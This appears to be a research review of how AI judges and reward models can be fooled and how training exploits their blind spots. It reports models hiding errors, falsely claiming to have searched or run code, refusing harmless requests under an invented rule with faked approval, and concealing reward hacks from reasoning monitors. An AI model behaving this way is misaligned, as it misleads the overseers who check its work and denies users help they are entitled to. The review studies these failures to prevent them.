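The judges were instructed to ignore length, so in that sense these changes are errors. But filler also makes an answer less clear, and clarity was already the main difference between the two answers. To test whether a judge responds to length itself, it would be better to compare two responses of different lengths that readers find equally clear.

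The same reasoning applies to invented citations, which the 2026 judges also penalised. One was a quotation about birds leaving the nest, attributed to Nelson Mandela. Distrusting an invented quotation is sensible, so only a test with real citations could show whether the judges penalise good sources too.

Formatting can mislead even graders that resist other cues. When Zhou and colleagues removed formatting from the better response and added it to the worse one, Skywork-Reward-V2 got about a fifth of its originally correct comparisons wrong, roughly three times as many as with assertive wording. Since both responses changed, the result doesn't show whether the reward model raised the worse response's score for its added headings and bold text or lowered the better one's score for its plain text. Changing one response at a time would separate these effects.

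### Order, claimed popularity and self-praise

A judge that compares two responses may favour one because of its position. This bias was once among the largest, but it has nearly disappeared from the newest judges. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the responses, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance and GPT-4o changed 21, while the five 2026 judges changed between 1 and 6. Reward models usually score each response separately, so order can't affect them in this way.

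The bias also affects typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Eight of these models changed 8% to 24% of their verdicts when the options were swapped. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the effect but doubles the cost, and it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. In *Judging the Judges*, a swapping strategy lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on pairs designed to mislead judges, so asking in both orders may not be safe for every judge or every way of combining verdicts.

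A response can also contain praise for itself, such as a claim that it meets every requirement. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of such praise. Their closest test used a sentence outside the responses claiming that most people prefer one of them. When that sentence claimed that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse response, the 2026 judges changed only 1 to 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. In one explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 called the claimed majority irrelevant to accuracy.

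Two of the typed decision models changed 26 and 27 verdicts in the same test. Both are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which changed only 6 as an ordinary judge. The difference could come from their extra training, the form of the request or the missing explanation.

Self-praise may be harder for a judge to discount because it is part of the response and can look like a description of its content. For example, o3-mini praised the heading on the Tips advertisements without checking the heading's claim about their length. A direct test would add the same sentence of praise to the better response and then to the worse one.

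The probabilities from typed decision models also help explain why the effects of cues vary so much between studies. In most tests, the models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A benchmark with many close pairs will therefore show larger biases than one whose pairs differ clearly. Tone and citations were exceptions, and changed even confident verdicts.

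For a typical typed decision model, order, claimed majorities, tone and citations each moved the probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict. These shifts don't affect someone who uses only the verdict, but they would matter if the probability were used as a reward.

### Answers without content

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested judges that decide whether a response is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. On a substantial share of questions, several judges, including large commercial models, accepted responses that were only a punctuation mark or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

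Rewarding an empty response is a more serious failure than preferring longer or tidier ones, because a good answer can be long or well formatted, but an empty response is always wrong. The judge here was also given the correct answer, unlike Qwen's process reward model, which gave full marks to a response that only promised to solve the problem.

Zhao and colleagues then retrained a judge with extra examples, each containing only the opening sentence of a solution and labelled as incorrect. The retrained judge accepted almost none of the empty responses. The judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Anyone about to use a grader for training can easily check it by submitting a few empty responses.

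## When does training exploit what a grader overlooks?

A grader's mistakes do more harm in training than in evaluation, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses which behaviour scores highly when an evaluator sees only part of what an agent did.

### When hiding an error pays

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only the log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log normally shows the error. But if the agent suppresses error messages, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

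Stopping after the driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation is worth 11, and a logged failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the evaluator subtracts another point for concealment. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator estimates a 50% chance that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure. The evaluator then values such a log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

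| | Success | Failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors logged, true value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors logged, value to the evaluator | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors hidden, true value | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Errors hidden, value to the evaluator | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors lowers the true average by half a point but raises the apparent average by a full point, so training on this feedback teaches the agent to hide them. The evaluator already assigns a fairly high probability to a hidden failure, but it would rate a silent log below an open failure only if that probability were above 5/6 (83%). In general, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$, where $r$ is the penalty for concealment (1 in this example).

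Too much suspicion also does harm. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%. The agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the evaluator values the resulting log at −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors logged averages −2.5, which is higher. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because it proves the agent isn't hiding anything.

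Lang and colleagues define both failures in terms of the evaluator's errors. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a run $s$ and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ its value to the evaluator. The overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value than a reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value than the reference policy. The agent that hides errors shows deceptive inflation, and the one that attempts a hopeless installation shows overjustification.

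If training on partial observations picks the wrong policy, at least one of the two must occur. Write $J$ for a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent value. From the definitions,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-$$

where the bars denote averages. The wrong policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best one, so the left side is larger for it. Either $\overline{E}^+$ must then be larger, which makes it deceptive inflation, or $\overline{E}^-$ must be smaller, which makes it overjustification.

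Lang and colleagues considered human evaluators, but this step assumes nothing specific to people, so it also holds for an AI judge whose score depends on a partial view. The gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, which is unrealistic for both people and AI judges.

A developer could also try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. When Lang and colleagues gave the reward-learning method an exact model of what the evaluator saw and believed, it found the best policy in three of four test settings, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the method can't infer from the evaluator's choices how much each kind of success is worth.

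### Which loophole a policy finds first

The theory describes the policy with the highest apparent value, but training may never find it. Training can reinforce a behaviour only if the policy sometimes produces it and the grader rewards it more than the policy's other attempts. For example, a judge that sees only the refund agent's reply gives no extra reward for skipping the eligibility check unless skipping it changes the reply. Skipping would increase the reward if the check sometimes made the agent refuse a refund and the judge scored replies that granted one higher.

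Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether these two conditions predict what a policy will exploit. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using a judge's comparison with a reference answer as the only reward. They tracked 14 kinds of response without a solution, such as stray symbols, a bare claim to be correct or text posing as an instruction to the grader. Before each run, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern (its propensity $\hat p$) and how often the judge accepted it (its false positive rate, FPR). With $N$ responses per training step, a pattern's *exposure* is the expected number of rewarded responses per step:

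$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

In the study, $N$ was 256. Here is the calculation for three patterns with invented rates:

| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Share the judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 40% | 4.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| C | 6% | 5% | 0.8 |

Exposure points to pattern A, whereas auditing only the judge would point to B and looking only at the policy would point to C.

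Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest false positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2, but in 5 it was highest on neither of these two factors. Six further runs used only two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was lower on one of the two factors. The pattern with higher exposure was exploited first in all six.

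Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, the use of a pattern rose sharply after the policy had been rewarded for between 234 and 804 responses containing it. If it took 400 such responses, pattern A would need about 100 steps at its initial rate and pattern B about 350. The actual times are shorter because the policy produces a pattern more often as training rewards it.

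A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned from another, was more accurate on the policy's own answers (98% compared with 93%). But it accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

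Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the policy, because only 19 of its 174,760 original responses fitted one of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the total exposure would have been below 0.03, whereas no pattern in the main runs took off below 1.92. They planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The results therefore show which loophole a policy will exploit once it has some tendency towards several, but not how often ordinary policies have such tendencies. The main runs also started from only three prepared policies, so the 12 successes aren't fully independent.

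All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time. On easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time, there was none. Each response's advantage depends on how the other responses to the same problem did. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, an accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

When rewards are normalized within a group of eight responses, an accepted response has an advantage of about 2.5 if the judge accepts only that response and about 0.5 if it accepts six of the eight. Training therefore reinforces an accepted exploit much more strongly when the honest attempts fail.

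Training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. Pattern A, with its 40% acceptance rate, would beat the average on hard problems but fall below it on easy ones, where training would discourage it. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, but the difference in acceptance rates remained when Lyu and colleagues compared problems from one source.

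Blocking a single loophole may not help for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that had been exploited first. Another pattern took over, and exploitation was delayed by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure had correctly predicted which pattern would take over in three of the four runs, and the false positive rate in none. But exposure doesn't predict later changes. In several runs, once the first pattern had become common, it was displaced by one that the judge accepted more often.

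More capable policies may find loopholes by reasoning rather than by chance. OpenAI has published examples of a model working out in detail how a training environment probably calculates its score. Such a policy might exploit the grader deliberately, and samples taken before training could then underestimate how likely it is to do so.

### Biases that accompany good work

The patterns in that study contain no answer at all. A policy can also exploit a grader while still answering, for example by adding praise for its own response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL to study this. Because nobody knows all of a real judge's biases, they added a known one. The reward is

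$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot b$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's score on a rubric, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 if not. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5. A response that scores 0.6 on the rubric therefore loses to one that scores 0.3 and praises itself, which gets 0.8.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on instruction following and health questions. They rewarded four features: specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. By their definition, hacking began once the biased reward had diverged from the unbiased one and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. This happened in six of the eight combinations of task and feature.

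They suspected that a policy discovers a bias sooner if the feature tends to occur in good responses. They measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio. If $B$ means that a response has the feature and $T$ that it does the task well,

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,\big(1 - P(B \mid T)\big)}{P(B \mid \neg T)\,/\,\big(1 - P(B \mid \neg T)\big)}$$

If 10% of good responses and 17% of the others praised themselves, for example, the odds ratio would be 0.54.

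| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier for features with higher odds ratios. A plausible reason is that training reinforces everything in a successful response, so a feature that often appears in successful responses becomes more common even without its bonus. But there are only six cases, and how often the policy initially produced each feature may also matter. Hacking did not occur in two combinations, blessing phrases in instruction following and the special format in health answers. Wang and colleagues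 suspect this is because the features are rare in those tasks. That fits the exposure result, since training can't reward a feature that never appears.

Once hacking had begun, how fast it grew depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature, and changing $\alpha$ had little effect on the speed. Hacking grew rapidly for every feature except the format, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time when simply asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

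The hacked policies also got worse at their tasks. Training with the unbiased judge raised the score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On a rule-checked benchmark of instruction following, the self-praising policy scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after unbiased training. But it scored higher than the unbiased policy on Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by an AI judge (10.5 versus 8.5), so Arena-Hard alone would not have revealed the damage.

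### Policies that learn to fool a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for existing biases, whereas CHERRL adds one on purpose. They used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly large open model, as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. Each smaller judge then provided the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

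Policies trained against the direct judges showed ordinary reward hacking. Most eventually got the top score from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Using larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained against the reasoning judges appeared to succeed, scoring well with both the judge they trained against and the gold-standard judge.

The researchers then read the responses. One policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmless requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added text that made it look as if someone else had assessed and approved the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected. The gold-standard judge had instructions meant to prevent such tricks, and several attempts to strengthen those instructions failed.

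The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A related policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of responses, wrote extra requirements into its response and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's requirements.

Agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set didn't predict which smaller judges would produce policies that also fooled it. A direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with it slightly better than a reasoning judge with 4 billion (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 and 0.86), yet the policies trained with them turned out very differently. Training on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning seems to have been important, because reasoning judges that weren't trained on it produced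 policies that fooled only the training judge. Perhaps imitating that reasoning also gave the small judges the larger model's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool a small judge could also fool the larger one.

The successful strategy also took a long time to appear. Scores from the gold-standard judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Lyu and colleagues' runs lasted only 300 steps, so a pattern that stayed rare might have become common with more training. The starting policy mattered too, since policies built on two Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard.

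### Cases from ordinary training

In these experiments, the researchers controlled the reward, so they could see what caused the hacking. When a released model behaves oddly, usually only its developer can check whether a grader was responsible.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced a harmless habit, ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, to its training of a "Nerdy" personality. A reward signal in that training had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. The habit also spread to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training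 before OpenAI found the cause. The grader's role is well supported because OpenAI itself identified the faulty signal.

In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI describes another case, in which a training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool. GPT-5.1 learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI says this made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. The reward apparently depended on whether the model used the tool, not on what it used it for. OpenAI names the bug as the cause, but the quoted passage doesn't include the evidence.

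Other cases rest on inference. In a post about OpenAI's reasoning models, Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to factor a seven-digit number by trying every possible divisor and then to say whether it had skipped any steps. The model often skipped steps and claimed that it hadn't. They suggest that this comes from a stage of training in which a reward model scored the reply without seeing the reasoning. Such a reward model can't check whether the model followed the prescribed method, so a false assurance can score higher than an honest admission.

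As a rough test, they compared o1 with o1-preview, which they say did not go through that stage. Across five versions of the request, their table shows false assurances in 123 of 150 responses from o1 and 61 of 151 from o1-preview. (The percentages in their text, 27% and 6.7%, don't match the table.) The difference is large, but the two models' training may also differ in other ways.

They also expect a model to give more false assurances when it is confident of its answer, because the answer is then less likely to be wrong and expose the lie. The evidence for this prediction is weaker. A hint that the number was prime did make o3-mini give more false assurances. But o1-preview gave the fewest with the strongest hints, although the wording of the final question also varied between versions.

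The research lab Transluce reported similar behaviour in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The model claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. Transluce suggested that training that rewards only outcomes was one possible cause, but it had no access to the training, so the grader's role is again a hypothesis. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the grader sees the reasoning and tool calls, and comparing how often each copy claims work it didn't do.

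## Which parts should a grader be shown?

A grader should usually see tool calls and their results, because training can exploit what the grader overlooks. But showing a judge more of the transcript sometimes makes its verdicts worse, and if the policy's private reasoning affects its reward, training can change what the policy writes there.

### The material behind an answer

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured what a judge gains from seeing the material that an answer had to respect, such as the article behind a summary. They gave the same judge each output twice, once with this material and once without, changing nothing else in the prompt. The outputs came from seven public datasets.

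In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant has three retrieved passages and replies that they don't settle the question. In three attempts, a judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it. When it also saw the passages, it objected that the first one gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Three judges also assessed 1,100 claims, with or without the document each claim was based on. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Without the document, the choice of judge changed balanced accuracy by at most 0.022, even though the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest,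 Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The effect on recall is less certain. On another dataset, showing the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% when a language model decided which complaints matched which errors. When a complaint only had to quote the faulty text, the judge did slightly better without the source (95% compared with 92%). This is because judges without the source flag most of the text, even in answers with no errors (73% to 80% of it, compared with 25% to 57% for judges with the source).

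Showing a judge the source doesn't always help. For summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge couldn't make good use of so much text. For translations out of English, it lowered recall by 7 to 11 points.

A judge without the right material does more damage when a system acts on its feedback. In one test, a model had to follow instructions with constraints that a program could check. Its first responses met 84% of the constraints. After it revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met 70%. When the model was told to revise without any feedback, they met 87%. Hiding only the constraints from the judge did nearly as much damage as hiding the whole task, and it is closer to real use, where a judge may see the customer's request but not the company's policy.

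### Substitutes for the source

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question and could give the judge that instead of a long source. Kumar and colleagues tried this on summaries of news articles, using a human-written summary as the reference. The judge had to flag sentences with factual errors. Precision here is the share of flagged sentences that contained an error.

| Judge sees the summary and | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision |
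|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.544 |
| The reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.535 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 |

(The 95% follows from the other published figures.)

Showing the judge the reference summary along with the article removed 82% of the precision gained from showing the article, even though the reference was correct. The likely reason is that two good summaries of an article can include different facts. If a true sentence has no counterpart in the reference, the judge may call it unsupported without looking for it in the article. The result comes from one judge and one dataset, but two repeats with new verdicts reproduced it.

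The reference answer helped when each question had only one right answer. Balanced accuracy on these questions was 0.645 with neither the source material nor the reference, 0.852 with the source material, and 0.919 with the reference alone. Some of that advantage is automatic, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

An agent's transcript is probably more like a summary than a single answer, because agents can often complete a task in several valid ways. A judge that compares each run with one reference transcript might flag harmless differences, though nobody seems to have tested this. For the refund agent, it would be safer to give the judge the written procedure, since it states what every valid run must contain.

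Showing a judge source passages from a different question is worse than showing it none. With the wrong passages, the judge found 76% of the errors, compared with 61% when it had no passages, but it also raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer instead of 12.4. With the right passages, it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. Measuring only recall would therefore have made the wrong passages look helpful.

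Even the question can mislead a judge that has no source. On one set of factual questions, such a judge flagged 20% of correct answers when given only the answer and 54% when also given the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompted the judge to recall its own answer and mark down answers that differed from it. The two prompts also differed in wording, which may account for part of the increase.

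### How much of the source is enough

Long transcripts are expensive to grade, so developers may want to show the judge only extracts. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. Recall fell from 0.927 with the full source to 0.908 with the extracts. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the target the researchers had set in advance.

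This kind of selection starts from what the answer claims, so it may work badly for omissions. In the refund case, the reply says only that €80 is on its way. The records closest to that claim are the order total and the payment, and both are correct. A selector that looked for text about the €80 would probably leave out the rule that requires an eligibility check. Including irrelevant material is the smaller risk. When Kumar and colleagues mixed the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents, recall fell by only 2 to 5 points.

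### Tool calls that never reached the judge

Part of a transcript can also be left out by accident. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that converted agents' transcripts into text for a judge. The program copied the text of each message but left out the separate field that holds the tool calls. Agents often call a tool without writing anything, so 53 of the 60 steps the judge had to assess were blank.

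Xia and colleagues restored the calls and compared the verdicts of five judges. The transcripts came from AgentProcessBench, where human annotators had labeled 30 of the steps as mistakes and 30 as correct. The table shows how many steps each judge flagged when the transcript ended at the step being judged. A step counted as flagged only if the judge flagged it twice.

| Judge | Mistakes flagged, calls missing | Mistakes flagged, calls restored | Correct steps flagged, calls missing | Correct steps flagged, calls restored |
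|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

With the calls restored, Opus 5 flagged 18 more mistakes, while three of the other judges each flagged two or three fewer. All five still became better at telling mistakes from correct steps. Each judge flagged at most 7 more mistakes than correct steps without the calls, and 10 to 18 more with them. This agrees with Ghafouri's result that the view mattered much more than the instruction.

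None of the verdicts showed that anything was missing. Opus 5 usually declined to decide on blank steps, while Luna flagged 22 of the 27 blank steps that were correct. The judges could answer only "yes", "no" or "cannot decide", and an option for incomplete input might have exposed the problem much sooner.

The omission also distorted the pipeline's main result, which was whether judges assess a step differently once they see what happened next. With the calls missing, showing Opus 5 the rest of the transcript increased the number of mistakes it flagged from 2 to 17. With the calls restored, the number rose only from 20 to 22. Most of the apparent benefit of hindsight was therefore due to the missing calls.

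The pipeline checked its files by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, so a file that lacked the tool calls from the start still passes.

Xia and colleagues propose four tests that don't require running the judge:

- Convert a message whose only content is a tool call, and look for the call in the output.
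- Break each requirement that a checking program is supposed to enforce, and see whether the program objects.
- Make a check fail, and confirm that the later steps stop.
- Change a file after its last check, and confirm that the judge never receives it.

The original pipeline failed versions of all four. Two checking programs, written separately from the same plan, both accepted a tool result that no call had produced. In other tests, a stand-in for the judge read files from a failed build and files that had changed after they were checked. Added controls stopped 18 of 19 planted faults before the stand-in read anything. The remaining fault was a leftover script that never ran. The researchers wrote both the controls and the faults for this one pipeline, so the controls may catch fewer faults elsewhere.

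### What happens when the reward depends on private reasoning

A grader can learn things from a model's private reasoning that the rest of the transcript doesn't show, such as whether the model took a shortcut deliberately. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning works far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Judges of web agents also accepted fewer successful runs when the reasoning was missing.

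When a grader marks down a shortcut that the policy admits to, the policy can raise its score either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it.

Google found evidence of the second in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any released model. As training went on, the model openly discussed shortcuts less often, with terms related to hacking becoming 61% less frequent. But features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

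The 61% refers to how often the terms appeared, so the number of openly discussed hacks may have fallen much less. Suppose the total number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and left out about 11. At the end there would be 126, and it would mention about 80 and leave out about 46. Mentioned hacks would have fallen by about 10%, while unmentioned ones quadrupled. A monitor that read the reasoning could still have found most of the hacks, but anyone who judged progress by how often the model talked about hacking would have thought hacking was declining.

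In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, though this compares only two runs.

The result also fits earlier research on training a model against a monitor of its reasoning, including *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025). *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites the first paper and several later studies for the finding that such training can make the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

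It is much harder to say how much pressure is safe. OpenAI investigated its own accidental grading of reasoning and found no measurable effect on the graders' scores. The models' reasoning also stayed about as informative, according to a general measure. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the reasoning wasn't seriously damaged, but points out that neither test would detect the loss of something rare.

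Redwood imagines that a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected transcripts and gets a lower score each time. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training transcripts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would happen in about 15 transcripts per million. (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) In a very large training run, even that might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, and the general measure would hardly change. Redwood thinks there is about a 3% chance that the models learned to suppress something this concerning.

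### Grading only the output can also leave reasoning uninformative

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it will reveal a hack. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models on three tasks, with rewards that depended only on the output. They trained each model once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one:

| Task | What the flawed reward favours |
|---|---|
| Write a response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
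| Score two equally good responses | Preferring the one from Gemini to the one from Claude |
| Write code that passes all the tests | Passing some of the tests but not all |

The models trained on flawed rewards hacked in 59% to 100% of their responses, depending on the model and task. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged only 18% of the hacks on average when given the request, the purpose of the task and the reasoning. On the length task, responses could be three times as long as allowed even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit. In other cases, the models stopped reasoning in detail.

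One of Yan and Hewitt's measures asks whether the monitor can tell which reward a model was trained on. It multiplies the share of transcripts from flawed-reward models that the monitor flags (TPR) by the share from correct-reward models that it leaves alone (TNR):

$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25. Luna averaged 0.17, and its best result for any model and task was 0.34.

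The monitor didn't see the outputs, so these hacks weren't necessarily hard to detect. A word count would have caught every response that was too long. The models may not have been hiding anything, either. A model can learn by trial and error to write longer responses without reasoning about length. Similarly, the reward never requires it to explain why it prefers Gemini. In Google's run, the model initially mentioned almost 89% of its hacks, perhaps because those took some planning. Reasoning is probably most informative about behaviour that a model has to work out in writing.

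Yan and Hewitt propose a way to make reward hacks visible without knowing the flaw in advance, though somebody still has to fix the reward. A language model looks at responses from across the training run that received different rewards and guesses what the reward favours. They then add this description to the prompt during training, which teaches the policy to mention it. Afterwards, the policy wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution" in its reasoning, and the monitoring scores rose by an average of 0.24 or 0.42, depending on the measure.

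### Reading the reasoning without rewarding it

Google says its policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and cites the accidental run as an example of why. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations share this concern. They describe the ability to monitor reasoning as "new and fragile" in the subtitle of their joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-AI's safety reward model for R1 did score the reasoning, which is easier to defend if users will read that reasoning.

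A grader used in training can detect many faults almost as well without seeing the model's reasoning. The tool calls show the skipped eligibility check, and the grader can detect a false promise by comparing the reply with the tool results. It misses more when the model does the work itself in its reasoning, as in the factoring task that Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini.

A developer can reduce this loss by having a separate monitor read the reasoning and using its findings to fix the grader. If the model writes that it will pass the tests by hard-coding the answers, the developer can add tests that hard-coded answers fail. The shortcut then gets no reward, whether or not the reasoning mentions it. Deleting the flagged transcripts from the training data would be riskier, because hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention would stay in. Choosing between several trained models by how few signs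 of hacking appear in their reasoning has a milder form of the same problem, since it can favour the model whose reasoning reveals the least.

Such a rule is hard to follow, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has followed it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later built a system to scan past training runs for accidental grading of reasoning, and found that it had happened there too.

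Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this one rule. Training on a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs can pick up uninformative reasoning from them. Redwood thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

The reasoning may become less informative even if nobody grades it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do far more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still found the reasoning legible and informative.

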